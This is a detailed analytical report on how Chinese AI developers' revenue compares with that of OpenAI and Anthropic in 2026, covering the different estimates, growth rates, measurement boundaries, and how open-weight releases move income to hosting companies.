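| None (Rhodium's figures) | 10.7 | 10.2% |
| ByteDance at $2.0 billion | 8.7 | 8.3% |
| Z.ai at $1.8 billion | 10.9 | 10.4% |
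| DeepSeek at $1.0 billion | 11.2 | 10.7% |
| Alibaba at $4.9 billion | 13.2 | 12.6% |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all at the higher figures | 13.9 | 13.2% |

The disagreements over Z.ai and DeepSeek got the most attention because outlets printed different numbers, but each changes the ratio of Chinese to American revenue by half a percentage point or less. ByteDance and Alibaba could change it by about two points. Nothing in the table would bring the ratio close to a fifth or as low as a twentieth.

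### Epoch AI's count

*How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, an Epoch AI report of 6 October by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho, covers all of Rhodium's seven companies except Kuaishou.

张 gives the amounts, which make it possible to compare the two counts company by company:

| Company | Rhodium ($ billion) | Epoch AI ($ billion) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
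| Z.ai | 1.6 | 1.8 | +0.2 |
| Moonshot | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Kuaishou | about 0.4 | not counted | −0.4 |
| Total | 10.7 | 11.0 | +0.3 |

Epoch's $11.0 billion is 10.5 percent of $105 billion. The totals are close partly because Epoch's higher figures for Z.ai and DeepSeek make up for the absence of Kuaishou.

Epoch and Rhodium give the same rounded figures for ByteDance, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, probably because they used the same press reports and company statements, or because Epoch took some figures from Rhodium, whose report came out almost three weeks earlier. The match doesn't prove copying, since two good independent estimates should agree. But two teams working separately from raw evidence would be unlikely to match on all four, because ByteDance and Moonshot don't publish accounts. Epoch can't have copied the American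 figure of $105 billion from Rhodium, because You and Bye published it three weeks before Rhodium did. Both organisations probably used the same newspaper reports for that figure.

Epoch's count is therefore useful mainly as a second estimate for DeepSeek. The EconoTimes article of 10 November adds no support because its figures (six firms, $11 billion and $105 billion) match Epoch's.

### Growth during 2026

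The inputs go out of date quickly. You and Bye wrote in a newsletter footnote that every other specialist model developer, including the Chinese labs, had a run rate below $1 billion "as of late 2025 or 2026". Three weeks later, Rhodium put Z.ai's run rate well above $1 billion and Moonshot's at $1 billion.

For some of the companies there are two dated figures, which are enough to work out an average rate of growth:

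| Company | Start | End | Multiple | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $74 million (January) | $1.6 billion (August) | 22 | 55% |
| MiniMax | $150 million (February) | $800 million (August) | 5.3 | 32% |
| Anthropic | $9 billion (end of 2025) | $65 billion (end of July) | 7.2 | 33% |
| OpenAI | $21.4 billion (end of 2025) | $40 billion (August) | 1.9 | 8% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $30 billion (end of 2025) | $105 billion (August) | 3.5 | about 18% |

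Z.ai stands out, but it started from a small base. Excluding installation work, it earned only about $28 million in all of 2025, so its annualized rate of $74 million in January was already a large increase. Its growth has also slowed, from roughly 84 percent a month between January and March to 45 percent a month afterwards, based on China AI Map's figure of about $250 million for March.

More surprisingly, MiniMax and Anthropic grew at practically the same rate, although Anthropic began the year with 60 times the revenue that MiniMax had in February. Small companies usually grow faster than large ones, because a few new customers can double their sales. It is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion of revenue to grow by over 100 percent a year, according to You and Bye, but Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in under three months.

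In dollars, the gap between Z.ai and Anthropic widened. Z.ai added about $1.5 billion of ARR between January and August, while Anthropic added $56 billion, 37 times as much, over roughly the same period.

Chinese developers' revenue seems to have risen relative to that of OpenAI and Anthropic. Four of the seven Chinese developers have revenue figures for 2025: about $221 million for ByteDance's model-as-a-service business, $150 million for Kling, $104.8 million for Z.ai and, according to Fortune, $79 million for MiniMax. Together they earned roughly $555 million, or 3.1 percent of the $17.7 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earned that year. By the summer of 2026 the same four accounted for $6.8 billion of Rhodium's Chinese total, or 6.5 percent of the $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of this increase comes from switching from a year's revenue to ARR, which favours the fastest-growing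 companies, and much of it depends on the doubtful ByteDance figure. Even so, the gap was probably narrowing in relative terms when Rhodium made its one-tenth estimate.

Whether the gap keeps narrowing also depends on the American companies. Their combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to nearly double again. You and Bye noticed this possible slowdown, but warned that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take the calculation literally.

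They offer two explanations for the rapid growth of 2026. It could be a single jump that began in late 2025, when coding agents (models that write and test software with little supervision) became good enough for everyday work. ChatGPT caused a similar jump in OpenAI's revenue, which grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. Alternatively, each new level of ability could attract new customers, and growth could stay high for years. The first explanation is better for the Chinese share, because Chinese developers will keep gaining if demand for coding agents levels off at the top of the market while cheaper models are still winning customers.

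### Figures after September

Anthropic's latest figure, $81 billion for 31 October, is newer than anything in Rhodium's or Epoch's count of the Chinese developers. OpenAI's $40 billion is from August. It isn't fair to divide August's Chinese revenue by American revenue that includes Anthropic's October figure. Doing so with Epoch's total would lower the Chinese share to 9.1 percent, which isn't a fair comparison either. A better question is how much the Chinese companies would have had to grow to keep their share.

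With Anthropic at $81 billion and OpenAI still at $40 billion, the American total is $121 billion. For a 10.2 percent share of that, or $12.3 billion, the Chinese developers would have needed to add $1.6 billion, or 15 percent, in about two months. Z.ai alone could have added that much, since two more months of growth at 45 percent would have raised its ARR by almost $1.8 billion. If OpenAI also kept growing at 8 percent a month, the American total would be nearer $128 billion and the Chinese developers would have needed to grow by 22 percent. That still looks achievable, so the share at the end of October was probably around a tenth or slightly higher.

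Huxiu cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's annualized revenue should pass $100 billion by the end of the year. If OpenAI keeps growing at 8 percent a month, the two companies' combined annualized revenue would then be about $155 billion. To keep their share, the Chinese developers would need $15.8 billion, which means growing by around 10 percent a month from August. Z.ai and MiniMax were growing at least three times as fast in the months before, but most of the Chinese total belongs to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose monthly growth is much harder to establish.

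## What the comparison counts and what it leaves out

ByteDance's and Alibaba's AI revenue is hard to measure partly because their AI business is not clearly separate from their other business. If a bank rents Alibaba's servers to run a free copy of Qwen, Alibaba earns money from AI without selling a model. Rhodium's one-tenth figure leaves out that rent and mainly counts income from selling models through APIs, subscriptions or contracts.

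Other people use the phrase more widely, to take in one or more of these:

- AI-related cloud sales, which include the computing power and storage that customers rent to train or run models, whoever made the models.
- Application income, which is what people pay for products built on models, such as coding tools or an app that identifies plants.
- Gains to an existing business, meaning the extra advertising or shopping that AI brings to a company that already sold advertisements or ran a shop.

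Almost everything OpenAI and Anthropic sell is AI, so the $105 billion covers the whole of both companies, including ChatGPT subscriptions. Under the same narrow definition, the ByteDance and Alibaba figures cover only a small part of each group, mainly model-as-a-service.

Rhodium's figure for Alibaba probably includes some revenue from applications as well. Alibaba Cloud quotes the group's chief executive, Eddie Wu, forecasting ARR from "model and application services" of more than 10 billion yuan in the June quarter and 30 billion by the end of the year. Rhodium's $2.4 billion for August is about 16 billion yuan, which falls between the two. Reaching 30 billion by December would take growth of about 17 percent a month. That is a company target, but it is well above the 10 percent or so that the Chinese total needs to keep its share.

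Even when a company sells only model access, part of the price is for computing. Alibaba's Model Studio platform sells GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek models alongside Qwen, and its price per token covers the chips as well as the model, according to Bamboo Works.

### Companies outside the comparison

The American figure leaves out Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Google is the biggest omission because it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to build the most capable models and sells its Gemini models through its own cloud.

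xAI hardly matters here. A chart by Voronoi, using Epoch AI's data, put its annualized revenue at $500 million in 2025. That figure is old, but even ten times as much would lower the Chinese share only to 9.7 percent. The smaller start-ups matter slightly more. In The Information's count of 34 leading AI start-ups earlier in 2026, the 32 besides OpenAI and Anthropic earned about $9 billion a year between them.

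Microsoft's cut of OpenAI's sales on Azure, which came to as much as $8 billion a year in the spring, is the closest there is to a usable figure for the company. Alibaba gets the same kind of income from selling GLM. The figure is only a minimum for Microsoft, because it excludes the company's own AI products and the computing it rents out.

The most obvious Chinese omissions are Tencent and Baidu. In mid-July, six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models, were Chinese, and Fortune (2026) lists Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi among their developers. Baidu was one of the top sellers of model-as-a-service in China in the first half of 2025, behind ByteDance and Alibaba, according to Caixin Global (2025). More companies keep entering the market, and Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, compares three recent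 entrants from other parts of the tech industry to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to build their own language models.

High usage doesn't guarantee much revenue, so estimating what these companies would add takes some guesswork. 张 cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that ByteDance's cloud arm handled 49.5 percent of the tokens that large models processed on China's public clouds in 2025. If it still had that share in July 2026 and every company charged about the same per token, ByteDance's $4 billion would imply a market of $8.1 billion. Subtracting ByteDance's and Alibaba's revenue leaves about $1.7 billion for everyone else, including Baidu and Tencent. Some of that may belong to start-ups that Rhodium already counts, so $1.7 billion is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. Both assumptions are shaky, but the omitted Chinese companies would have to earn several times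 this much to change the comparison much.

### Alibaba's cloud and shops

Alibaba gives Qwen away and rents out the machines to run it. A company that downloads the model still needs chips, storage and a network, and many companies would rather rent those than buy them. Wu describes this as a virtuous circle in which open models create demand for the cloud. He has an interest in describing it that way, but Alibaba's revenue supports him. Its AI Cloud and Compute Services division had revenue of $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 45 percent from a year earlier, which Alibaba (2026) called its fastest cloud growth in 22 quarters.

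Only part of that money comes from AI, despite the division's name. Alibaba separately reports revenue from "AI-related products", which include AI computing, model access and applications. This revenue was $1.824 billion in the second quarter, or about $7.3 billion a year. StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the company's call with investors, gives the same run rate in yuan, 49.5 billion, and says these products made up 35 percent of the cloud's sales to outside customers. If model and application services did reach 10 billion yuan that quarter, they were about a fifth of the 49.5 billion. Most of the rest was presumably computing.

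The next quarter was much bigger. 程 (2026) (Cheng), in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*, an article for the Beijing News, reports AI-related product revenue of 17.918 billion yuan for July to September. At the exchange rate in Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*, that is about $2.7 billion, or $10.7 billion a year. By coincidence, it equals Rhodium's total for all seven Chinese developers. It also means that Alibaba's wider AI revenue grew by about 45 percent in three months, or 13 percent a month. (China AI Map's lower figure of $4.9 billion, quoted earlier, is probably just older. The same growth rate would put the first quarter at about $5 billion.)

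Alibaba separately reports revenue from AI labs and applications, which was 4.44 billion yuan in the same quarter, according to the *Securities Times* report on iFeng. That would add about $2.7 billion a year if none of it is already counted under AI-related products.

The gains to Alibaba's shopping businesses are much harder to measure. 程 reports that Xianyu, its marketplace for second-hand goods, had 29 percent more paid orders than a year earlier, and that Alibaba credits AI features for making buying and selling easier. But Xianyu might have grown anyway, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of those orders AI brought in. Alibaba's e-commerce profit, on its own adjusted measure, rose by 243 percent over the same period, but AI can't be credited with much of that because Alibaba was also cutting its heavy losses on rapid delivery. Accio, Alibaba's AI tool for cross-border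 traders, is easier to classify because its fees are ordinary application income. It had 100,000 paying companies, twice as many as a quarter earlier.

### ByteDance's short dramas

The clearest example of indirect income comes from short dramas, which are soap operas cut into very brief episodes for phones. ByteDance's video-generation model, Seedance, has made them far cheaper to produce. 张 reports that about 128,000 came out in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 33,000 in all of 2025, and that more than 95 percent of the new ones were AI-generated.

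With about 1,400 new dramas a day, a producer has little hope of being noticed without advertising. So producers buy advertisements on ByteDance's Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. ByteDance can earn twice from the same drama, when the producer pays to generate the video and when the producer pays to promote it. The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic can include only the first payment. The advertising may well be worth more, and ByteDance earns that revenue even if the producer made the drama with Kuaishou's Kling.

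An industry insider told 张's source that advertisers of AI short dramas spent about 120 million yuan a day across ByteDance's platforms at the peak. Over a full year, that would be:

120 million × 365 = 43.8 billion yuan, or about $6.5 billion

This is more than the $4 billion of ARR that the comparison counts for ByteDance. But it is based on a peak daily figure from one anonymous person, and multiplying that by 365 assumes that the peak lasts. Not all of the money is new, either. AI dramas have probably displaced some conventional ones whose producers would also have bought advertisements. At most 6,400 of the first quarter's dramas were made without AI, compared with an average of about 8,250 dramas of all kinds per quarter in 2025. If half the spending was additional, AI brought ByteDance $3.3 billion a year this way, which is still large compared with its model sales.

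### The share under other boundaries

The table keeps Rhodium's figures except where a row says otherwise.

| What counts | Working ($ billion) | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium's comparison | 10.7 ÷ 105 | 10.2% |
| Only the four Chinese start-ups | (1.6 + 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5) ÷ 105 | 3.7% |
| Adding 32 other AI start-ups to the American side | 10.7 ÷ (105 + 9) | 9.4% |
| Adding Microsoft's cut of OpenAI sales | 10.7 ÷ (105 + 8) | 9.5% |
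| Adding the omitted Chinese cloud sellers | (10.7 + 1.7) ÷ 105 | 11.8% |
| Alibaba's AI-related products, April–June | (10.7 − 2.4 + 7.3) ÷ 105 | 14.9% |
| Alibaba's AI-related products, July–September | (10.7 − 2.4 + 10.7) ÷ 105 | 18.1% |
| Adding short-drama advertising at its peak | (10.7 + 6.5) ÷ 105 | 16.4% |
| Alibaba's July–September figure and the advertising | (10.7 − 2.4 + 10.7 + 6.5) ÷ 105 | 24.3% |

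The four start-ups' share is the best guide to how independent Chinese labs compare with independent American ones. It stays under 5 percent even with Epoch AI's higher figures for Z.ai and DeepSeek. For Alibaba, the July–September figure is a better match than the April–June one because average revenue over those three months approximates the level in mid-August, close to the date of the American figures. AI-related products supplied only 29 percent of revenue that quarter in Alibaba's "AI Cloud and Compute Services" division, so counting the whole division would overstate the Chinese share, raising it to about 43 percent.

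Wider totals also count some money twice. Rhodium Group describes the labs as major customers for the hyperscalers' computing. When a lab spends its customers' fees on Alibaba's servers, the same yuan can count as revenue for both the lab and Alibaba. Similarly, if someone pays $20 for a coding application and its maker spends $8 of that on model access, the two companies' revenues add up to $28.

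A count based on applications would probably make the Chinese share smaller. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* describes a ranking of the top 100 AI apps from private companies by annual recurring revenue in August 2025. Four Chinese developers made the list, led by the maker of the plant-identification app PictureThis. They earned $447 million, or 1.23 percent of the $36.4 billion total. That is 1.9 percent of the roughly $24 billion the ranking attributed to OpenAI and Anthropic, so including the other companies on the list lowers the Chinese figure by about a third.

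The ranking is more than a year old and leaves out publicly traded companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Its compilers also estimated revenue partly by tracking visitors who went on to payment services such as Stripe, a method that probably misses a lot of spending inside China. Their figure of $17 billion for OpenAI was well above the $13 billion in Epoch's data for the same month. Still, the revenue gap between Chinese developers and the two American companies is so wide that better data would be unlikely to close it.

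### Does the tenth understate China?

Huxiu argues that comparing ARR alone is incomplete because OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of the value of their models as revenue, while Chinese developers leave part of it with programmers, cloud companies and application makers. According to InoSMI's translation of the report on Epoch's study, most of the money from open models goes to outside hosts. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models also let factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI cheaply. A factory that uses a free copy of Qwen to waste less steel benefits without adding to any AI developer's ARR.

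This is a good argument that Chinese models are useful, but a weaker one about China's income, because much of the uncounted value ends up abroad. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and the American start-up Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Fortune. Any savings or profits from those uses go to companies in California.

American companies also earn AI revenue that the $105 billion leaves out. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent computing to AI developers, and Google and Meta can use AI to sell more advertising. It is inconsistent to add revenue from Alibaba's servers and Douyin's advertisements to the Chinese total and then divide it by the revenue of two American labs.

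But adding the extra income to both sides could still change the share. For it to stay at a tenth, the American side would have to gain almost ten dollars for every dollar added to the Chinese side. Using Alibaba's July to September figure for AI-related products adds $8.3 billion, so the American cloud companies would need to add about $81 billion, which is plausible. iFeng reports that Rhodium estimates Anthropic's gross margin at about 65 percent, so serving its customers costs around $23 billion a year. Most of that presumably pays for computing from other companies, and the figure excludes training and all spending by OpenAI and thousands of other customers.

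In advertising, the Chinese and American companies are much closer in size. ByteDance's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $120 billion, not far behind Meta's, according to Wallstreetcn, the site that carries 张's article. If AI raised both companies' sales by 5 percent, each would gain about $12 billion a year, and counting those gains would raise the Chinese share to 19 percent. Including Google's gains would lower that share, and including Tencent's would raise it slightly.

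A wide count that treated both countries alike would therefore probably put China somewhat above a tenth of the American level, but well below the 24 percent in the table's last row. China's spending on AI infrastructure is 15 to 20 percent of the American level, which may indicate a similar ratio, since companies build data centres to serve their own apps and advertising as well as to sell models. ByteDance and Alibaba can spend this wider income on chips, but Moonshot and DeepSeek can't, because they have no advertising platform or big cloud business.

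## Why open-weight models gain users but little revenue

Moonshot and DeepSeek also publish the weights of the models they sell, which lets other companies sell the same models. In June 2026, Lindy, a San Francisco AI start-up with 25 employees, had a monthly bill for API access that was larger than its payroll, so it switched its default model from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4. *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), an article from iFeng's technology desk, reports that Lindy says the switch cut the cost of running its models by about 95 percent. But DeepSeek gets none of what Lindy still spends on the model, because Lindy pays a hosting company, Atlas Cloud, for computing and doesn't pay for a licence.

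### How the money ends up with the hosts

A lab usually publishes an open-weight model's weights at about the time it starts selling access through its own API. Any company with enough chips can download the files and sell access too, usually without paying the lab a fee. Both sellers have to pay for computing, but only the lab has to pay for the research and training that produced the model.

Suppose a lab spends $100 million developing a model that costs 60 cents per million tokens to run, and charges $1. (The numbers are invented.) It earns 40 cents on every million tokens, so it recovers its $100 million after selling 250 trillion tokens. A host with the same running costs can charge 70 cents and still make a profit. The lab loses customers if it keeps charging $1, but if it matches the host's price, it earns only 10 cents per million tokens and has to sell 1,000 trillion to recover its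 $100 million.

Customers of an open-weight developer can leave easily, because the same weights give much the same answers wherever they run. A company that finds Z.ai's price for GLM too high can get GLM from another supplier, while one that finds Claude too expensive has to move to a different model and check that it does the job.

Large customers can run open-weight models on their own servers instead of paying a host. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, does this with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which it made the default models for its engineers. It cut its AI spending by nearly half while its token use kept growing, 凤凰网 reports. Z.ai and Moonshot earn nothing from Coinbase's use of their models.

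### What OpenRouter counts

Most of the public evidence on usage comes from OpenRouter, where developers can switch between hosts as well as between models. On 17 September, the day Rhodium published its estimate, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reported that Chinese models had processed more tokens there than American ones for the 20th week in a row. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, gave the figures for a week in October, and 凤凰网 those for a week in November:

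| Week of 2026 | All tokens (trillion) | Chinese models | American models | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 (48%) | 21.8 (17%) | 44.0 (35%) |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 (50%) | 19.0 (11%) | 66.3 (39%) |
| 2–8 November | 210 | 116 (55%) | – | – |

The remainder is suspiciously large, since few widely used models come from outside China and the United States. The national figures probably cover only the ten or so most-used models. In the October week, the top five models were all Chinese and processed 81.8 trillion tokens. That leaves just 4.9 trillion of the Chinese total for every other Chinese model on the platform, including Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax. Chu also reports that Chinese usage rose by 51 percent in a week, or about 29 trillion tokens, while usage of all models together rose by only 6 trillion. Models moving into the top ten would explain the difference.

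So the September ratio of almost three to one is unreliable. If all of the remainder had gone to American models, they would have been slightly ahead that week. By October, Chinese models led however the remainder was divided, because those counted made up more than half of all tokens.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly people building software. Programming grew from 11 percent of its tokens to more than half during 2025, according to Dataconomy, and agents produced more than half of the output. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, said Chinese open-weight models are "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". Agents use far more tokens than people do because they repeatedly reread the same files, so their owners have a strong reason to seek low prices.

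OpenRouter's traffic is a small and unusual part of the world market. People who use ChatGPT or Doubao directly don't go through OpenRouter, and neither does a bank with its own contract with Anthropic. Chu is wrong to describe the 172 trillion tokens as the total for AI models worldwide. DeepSeek said in November that just one of its products, the agent-running software Harness, was using about 92 trillion tokens a day. All of OpenRouter handled about 30 trillion a day that month.

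Egypt Independent makes a similar mistake when it says the "global usage" of Chinese open models rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30 percent in 2025. Those figures come from a study of usage on OpenRouter alone. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* gives the 2025 average as 11 percent and reports that the share has exceeded 30 percent every week since 8 February 2026. The growth is real and very fast, but it is among developers who compare models before choosing one.

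OpenRouter's rankings also don't separate the effect of open weights from that of a low price. The most-used model in the September week was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed American model, with 18.2 trillion tokens. OpenAI had cut its price by 80 percent six weeks earlier. A preview of Tencent's Hy4 ranked second. Tencent has kept its flagship models closed and sold them through its own cloud, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*.

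### Tokens and spending

Three sets of data give both the share of tokens and the share of money, which makes it possible to work out how much a model earns per token compared with everything else in the sample:

| Sample | Models | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Spending per token, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, summer 2026 | Anthropic's | 12% | About 50% | About 7 times as much |
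| Vercel, June 2026 | Open-weight | 29% | Under 4% | At most a tenth |
| Menlo Ventures survey, 2026 | Open-weight | 19% | 4% | Less than a fifth |

The OpenRouter figures come from an analysis cited in a Fortune commentary (2026). Vercel is an American cloud platform for developers, and its gateway passes requests from finished applications to the companies that run the models. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026) considers Vercel's data more telling than a test score because it reflects work that developers have already handed over to models. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, asked nearly 400 people in charge of AI at American companies about their spending, which totalled more than $4 billion. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in results that favour closed models. But Vercel's figures are less favourable to open models than Menlo's, so that interest probably hasn't skewed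 the results much.

Chinese models took 89 percent of what the companies in Menlo's survey spent on open-weight models, but open-weight models made up only 4 percent of all spending on models, so the Chinese share of the total was about 3.6 percent. Several Chinese outlets treated the 89 percent as a victory, according to 凤凰网. Moonshot's Kimi took 61 percent of open-weight spending, followed by DeepSeek with 15 percent and GLM with 11 percent. Not all of this money reaches the developers, because the survey counts what customers spend on a model, whoever hosts it.

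DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash shows how little revenue a huge number of tokens can bring in. It was OpenRouter's most-used model in the first week of November, with 53 trillion tokens. Yicai Global reported in September that about 90 percent of the model's tokens are cache reads, which are pieces of text that the host has already processed and stored. These cost about 0.6 cents per million tokens. For the rest, DeepSeek's own off-peak prices are 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens.

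Cache reads: 47.7 million million tokens × $0.006 = about $0.29 million

The rest, if all input: 5.3 million million tokens × $0.15 = about $0.80 million

The rest, if all output: 5.3 million million tokens × $0.60 = about $3.18 million

At those prices, the most popular model on the platform brought in between $1.1 million and $3.5 million that week for all its hosts combined, an annual rate of $56 million to $180 million. Revenue may have been higher because DeepSeek doubles its prices at peak hours, but Anthropic was earning about $1.6 billion a week by then.

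Spending on open models has still grown quickly. Menlo found that their use increased 22.5 times in a year, to about 2,900 trillion tokens a month, while the average price fell by about 70 percent, to 13 cents per million tokens. Ifeng (凤凰网) calculates that total spending grew more than sixfold. At that price and volume, spending would be around $4.5 billion a year. (The total must leave out a lot of use inside China, since Harness alone would account for nearly all of it.) Open models' share of American companies' spending nevertheless fell from 6 percent to 4 percent, because spending on closed models grew even faster.

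### GLM-5.3-Flash

Epoch AI's study of Chinese developers' income shows that Z.ai is losing customers for one of its models, GLM-5.3-Flash, to other companies that host the model. GLM-5.3-Flash is a smaller, cheaper relative of Z.ai's flagship.

Z.ai had already tested the model on OpenRouter under the name ox-alpha, without revealing who had made it, and it rose to the top of the coding charts. On 26 August Z.ai put it on sale there at half price and published the weights under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone sell the model. 张 reports that outside companies began offering it within hours. One host, Featherless, advertised the model by telling readers how well ox-alpha had done, so Z.ai's trial helped promote a competitor's service.

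Twelve rival hosts offered the model after a day, and 26 did by 15 September, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Over those 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88 percent to 22 percent. Z.ai's average daily volume fell by 70 percent, although total use of the model grew by 17 percent.

The figures are consistent with one another. If the model's total use was 100 units at the start, Z.ai served 88 of them and its rivals 12. Twenty days later the total was 117, of which Z.ai served about 26 and its rivals about 91. Nearly four fifths of the rivals' growth was use that Z.ai lost, and the rest was new use. Total use would have had to quadruple for Z.ai to keep its original volume with only 22 percent of the tokens.

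Price explains only part of this. Eighteen of the 26 rivals charged at least as much as Z.ai, so some customers presumably cared more about speed, reliability or having an American supplier. Epoch found more broadly that a developer's share of its own model's usage shrinks markedly when it charges more than the cheapest host. If Z.ai's launch discount ended during the 20 days, that would also help explain the fall.

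The case is good evidence that a lab can lose most of a model's traffic very quickly, at least on a marketplace designed to make switching easy, but it isn't a good guide to Z.ai's business as a whole. In the week of 7 to 13 September, GLM-5.3-Flash processed 11.9 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. At Menlo's average price for open models, the two thirds of that traffic that Z.ai lost would be worth about $1 million a week, or $53 million a year. That is about 3 percent of Z.ai's ARR of $1.6 billion. Most of Z.ai's customers must buy from it in other ways, such as through its coding plan.

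The case also has no comparison group, so nobody knows how many people would have used GLM-5.3-Flash if Z.ai hadn't released the weights. The 17 percent measures growth after that release and doesn't include customers who first became interested in Z.ai because its earlier models were open.

Other models seem to follow the same pattern. According to EconoTimes, 24-hour OpenRouter figures from 16 September showed that outside hosts served about 75 percent of GLM-5's tokens and about 70 percent of DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

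### DeepSeek's 8 percent

Epoch AI also estimated that DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models. 张 presents this as a share of all spending on the models, while InoSMI, in its translation of the *South China Morning Post* article, says it is a share of spending through OpenRouter.

The narrower version must be right. If DeepSeek's ARR of $500 million to $1 billion were 8 percent of all spending on its models, the total would be $6 billion to $12.5 billion. Even the low end exceeds the $4.5 billion that Menlo's figures imply for all open models combined, and the high end exceeds the combined ARR of all seven Chinese developers.

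DeepSeek itself served 30 percent of V4 Pro's tokens on a single day, so 8 percent looks low even as a figure for OpenRouter. But the 8 percent is a share of money across all of DeepSeek's models, so the two figures could both be right if DeepSeek loses more of the traffic for its other models, or if the requests it keeps are mostly cheap cache reads.

DeepSeek may have made its own position worse on 17 August, when it raised prices for the V4 models by introducing new peak and off-peak rates. 虎嗅网 calls the rise an experiment in pricing power. Unlike closed models, the V4 models have public weights, so other providers can offer them too. The price rise therefore tests only how much customers want to buy from DeepSeek, and customers on OpenRouter don't seem to want that very much.

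The estimate can't show how much of DeepSeek's total use earns it money, because its app, its direct API customers and Harness are all outside OpenRouter. DeepSeek earned only $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report by The Information that Fortune (2026) summarizes. That is about $10 million a month, which is little for one of the best-known AI companies. If Rhodium's $500 million figure is for July, it looks high, because DeepSeek would have earned $42 million in that month alone, well over half of the seven-month total. But 凤凰网 reports that DeepSeek's annualized revenue reached $1 billion by the end of September, or about $83 million a month. If so, DeepSeek's revenue grew very rapidly elsewhere even though it lost most of the spending on OpenRouter.

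### Charging the hosts

In July, Goldman Sachs suggested that Chinese developers could start charging the cloud platforms that host and resell their models, an approach it called "paid weights" (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Individuals and small companies would still get the model files free.

By September 2026, Moonshot had started seeking payment from companies that host its models. It published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July under a modified MIT licence that requires hosts with more than $20 million in revenue to sign a separate agreement. The revenue of related companies counts towards the threshold, so Amazon can't avoid it by moving its hosting business into a small subsidiary. Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was seeking up to 30 percent of K3-related revenue on Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The Chinese news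 site ifeng (凤凰网) compares this to an app store's commission, although here the developer collects it from the platform. Amazon began offering K3 in September.

Z.ai has made similar deals. On 5 October Amazon added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock, its service for renting models, and will share revenue with Z.ai based on how much customers use the model. 张 writes that Z.ai has signed revenue-sharing agreements with several other large clouds in China and abroad, but the percentages are not public.

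According to Laurent's *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026), anyone can host GLM-5.3-Flash, one of Z.ai's two newest models, for free. The other, the larger GLM-5.3, has its own licence, which requires big hosting companies to pass a Z.ai security review. This requirement may really be about security, because Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. The review also gives Z.ai a chance to discuss payment before a large host can start selling the model.

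张 passes on three doubts about whether such licences will work:

- It is unclear whether anyone owns the copyright in a model's weights. American law generally protects only what a human has created, and an automated training process produces the weights.
- A lab can't easily find out which model a service is running, or how much the service earns from it.
- Moonshot's licence explicitly exempts companies that use K3 internally.

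The copyright problem is serious in principle but probably matters least for the largest customers. Amazon advertises the models it hosts by name and would rather pay a share than fight a supplier whose next model it also wants. Hosts below the $20 million limit owe nothing. The difficult cases are companies that build a model into a product under another name. Cursor acknowledged only later that its Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5, which it ran through the hosting company Fireworks. Because internal use is exempt, Coinbase could replace Kimi K2.7 with K3 and still pay Moonshot nothing.

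Competition between the labs will also limit what they can charge. If Moonshot takes 30 percent of K3 sales, hosts have a reason to steer customers towards GLM-5.3-Flash, which they can offer without paying a fee. 凤凰网 argues that no Chinese developer can be the first to leave the price war without losing customers, and a lab that charges hosting fees faces the same risk.

Menlo's figures give a rough upper limit for this income. If Chinese models account for 89 percent of the $4.5 billion spent on open models, or $4.0 billion, a 30 percent share would be $1.2 billion. Adding that to Rhodium's total would raise the Chinese share from 10.2 percent to 11.3 percent. The real amount would be smaller, because the calculation assumes that every host pays, every lab charges the full 30 percent, and none of the $4.0 billion already goes to the labs. The *South China Morning Post* wrote in October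 that it was too early to say how much the new arrangements would bring in.

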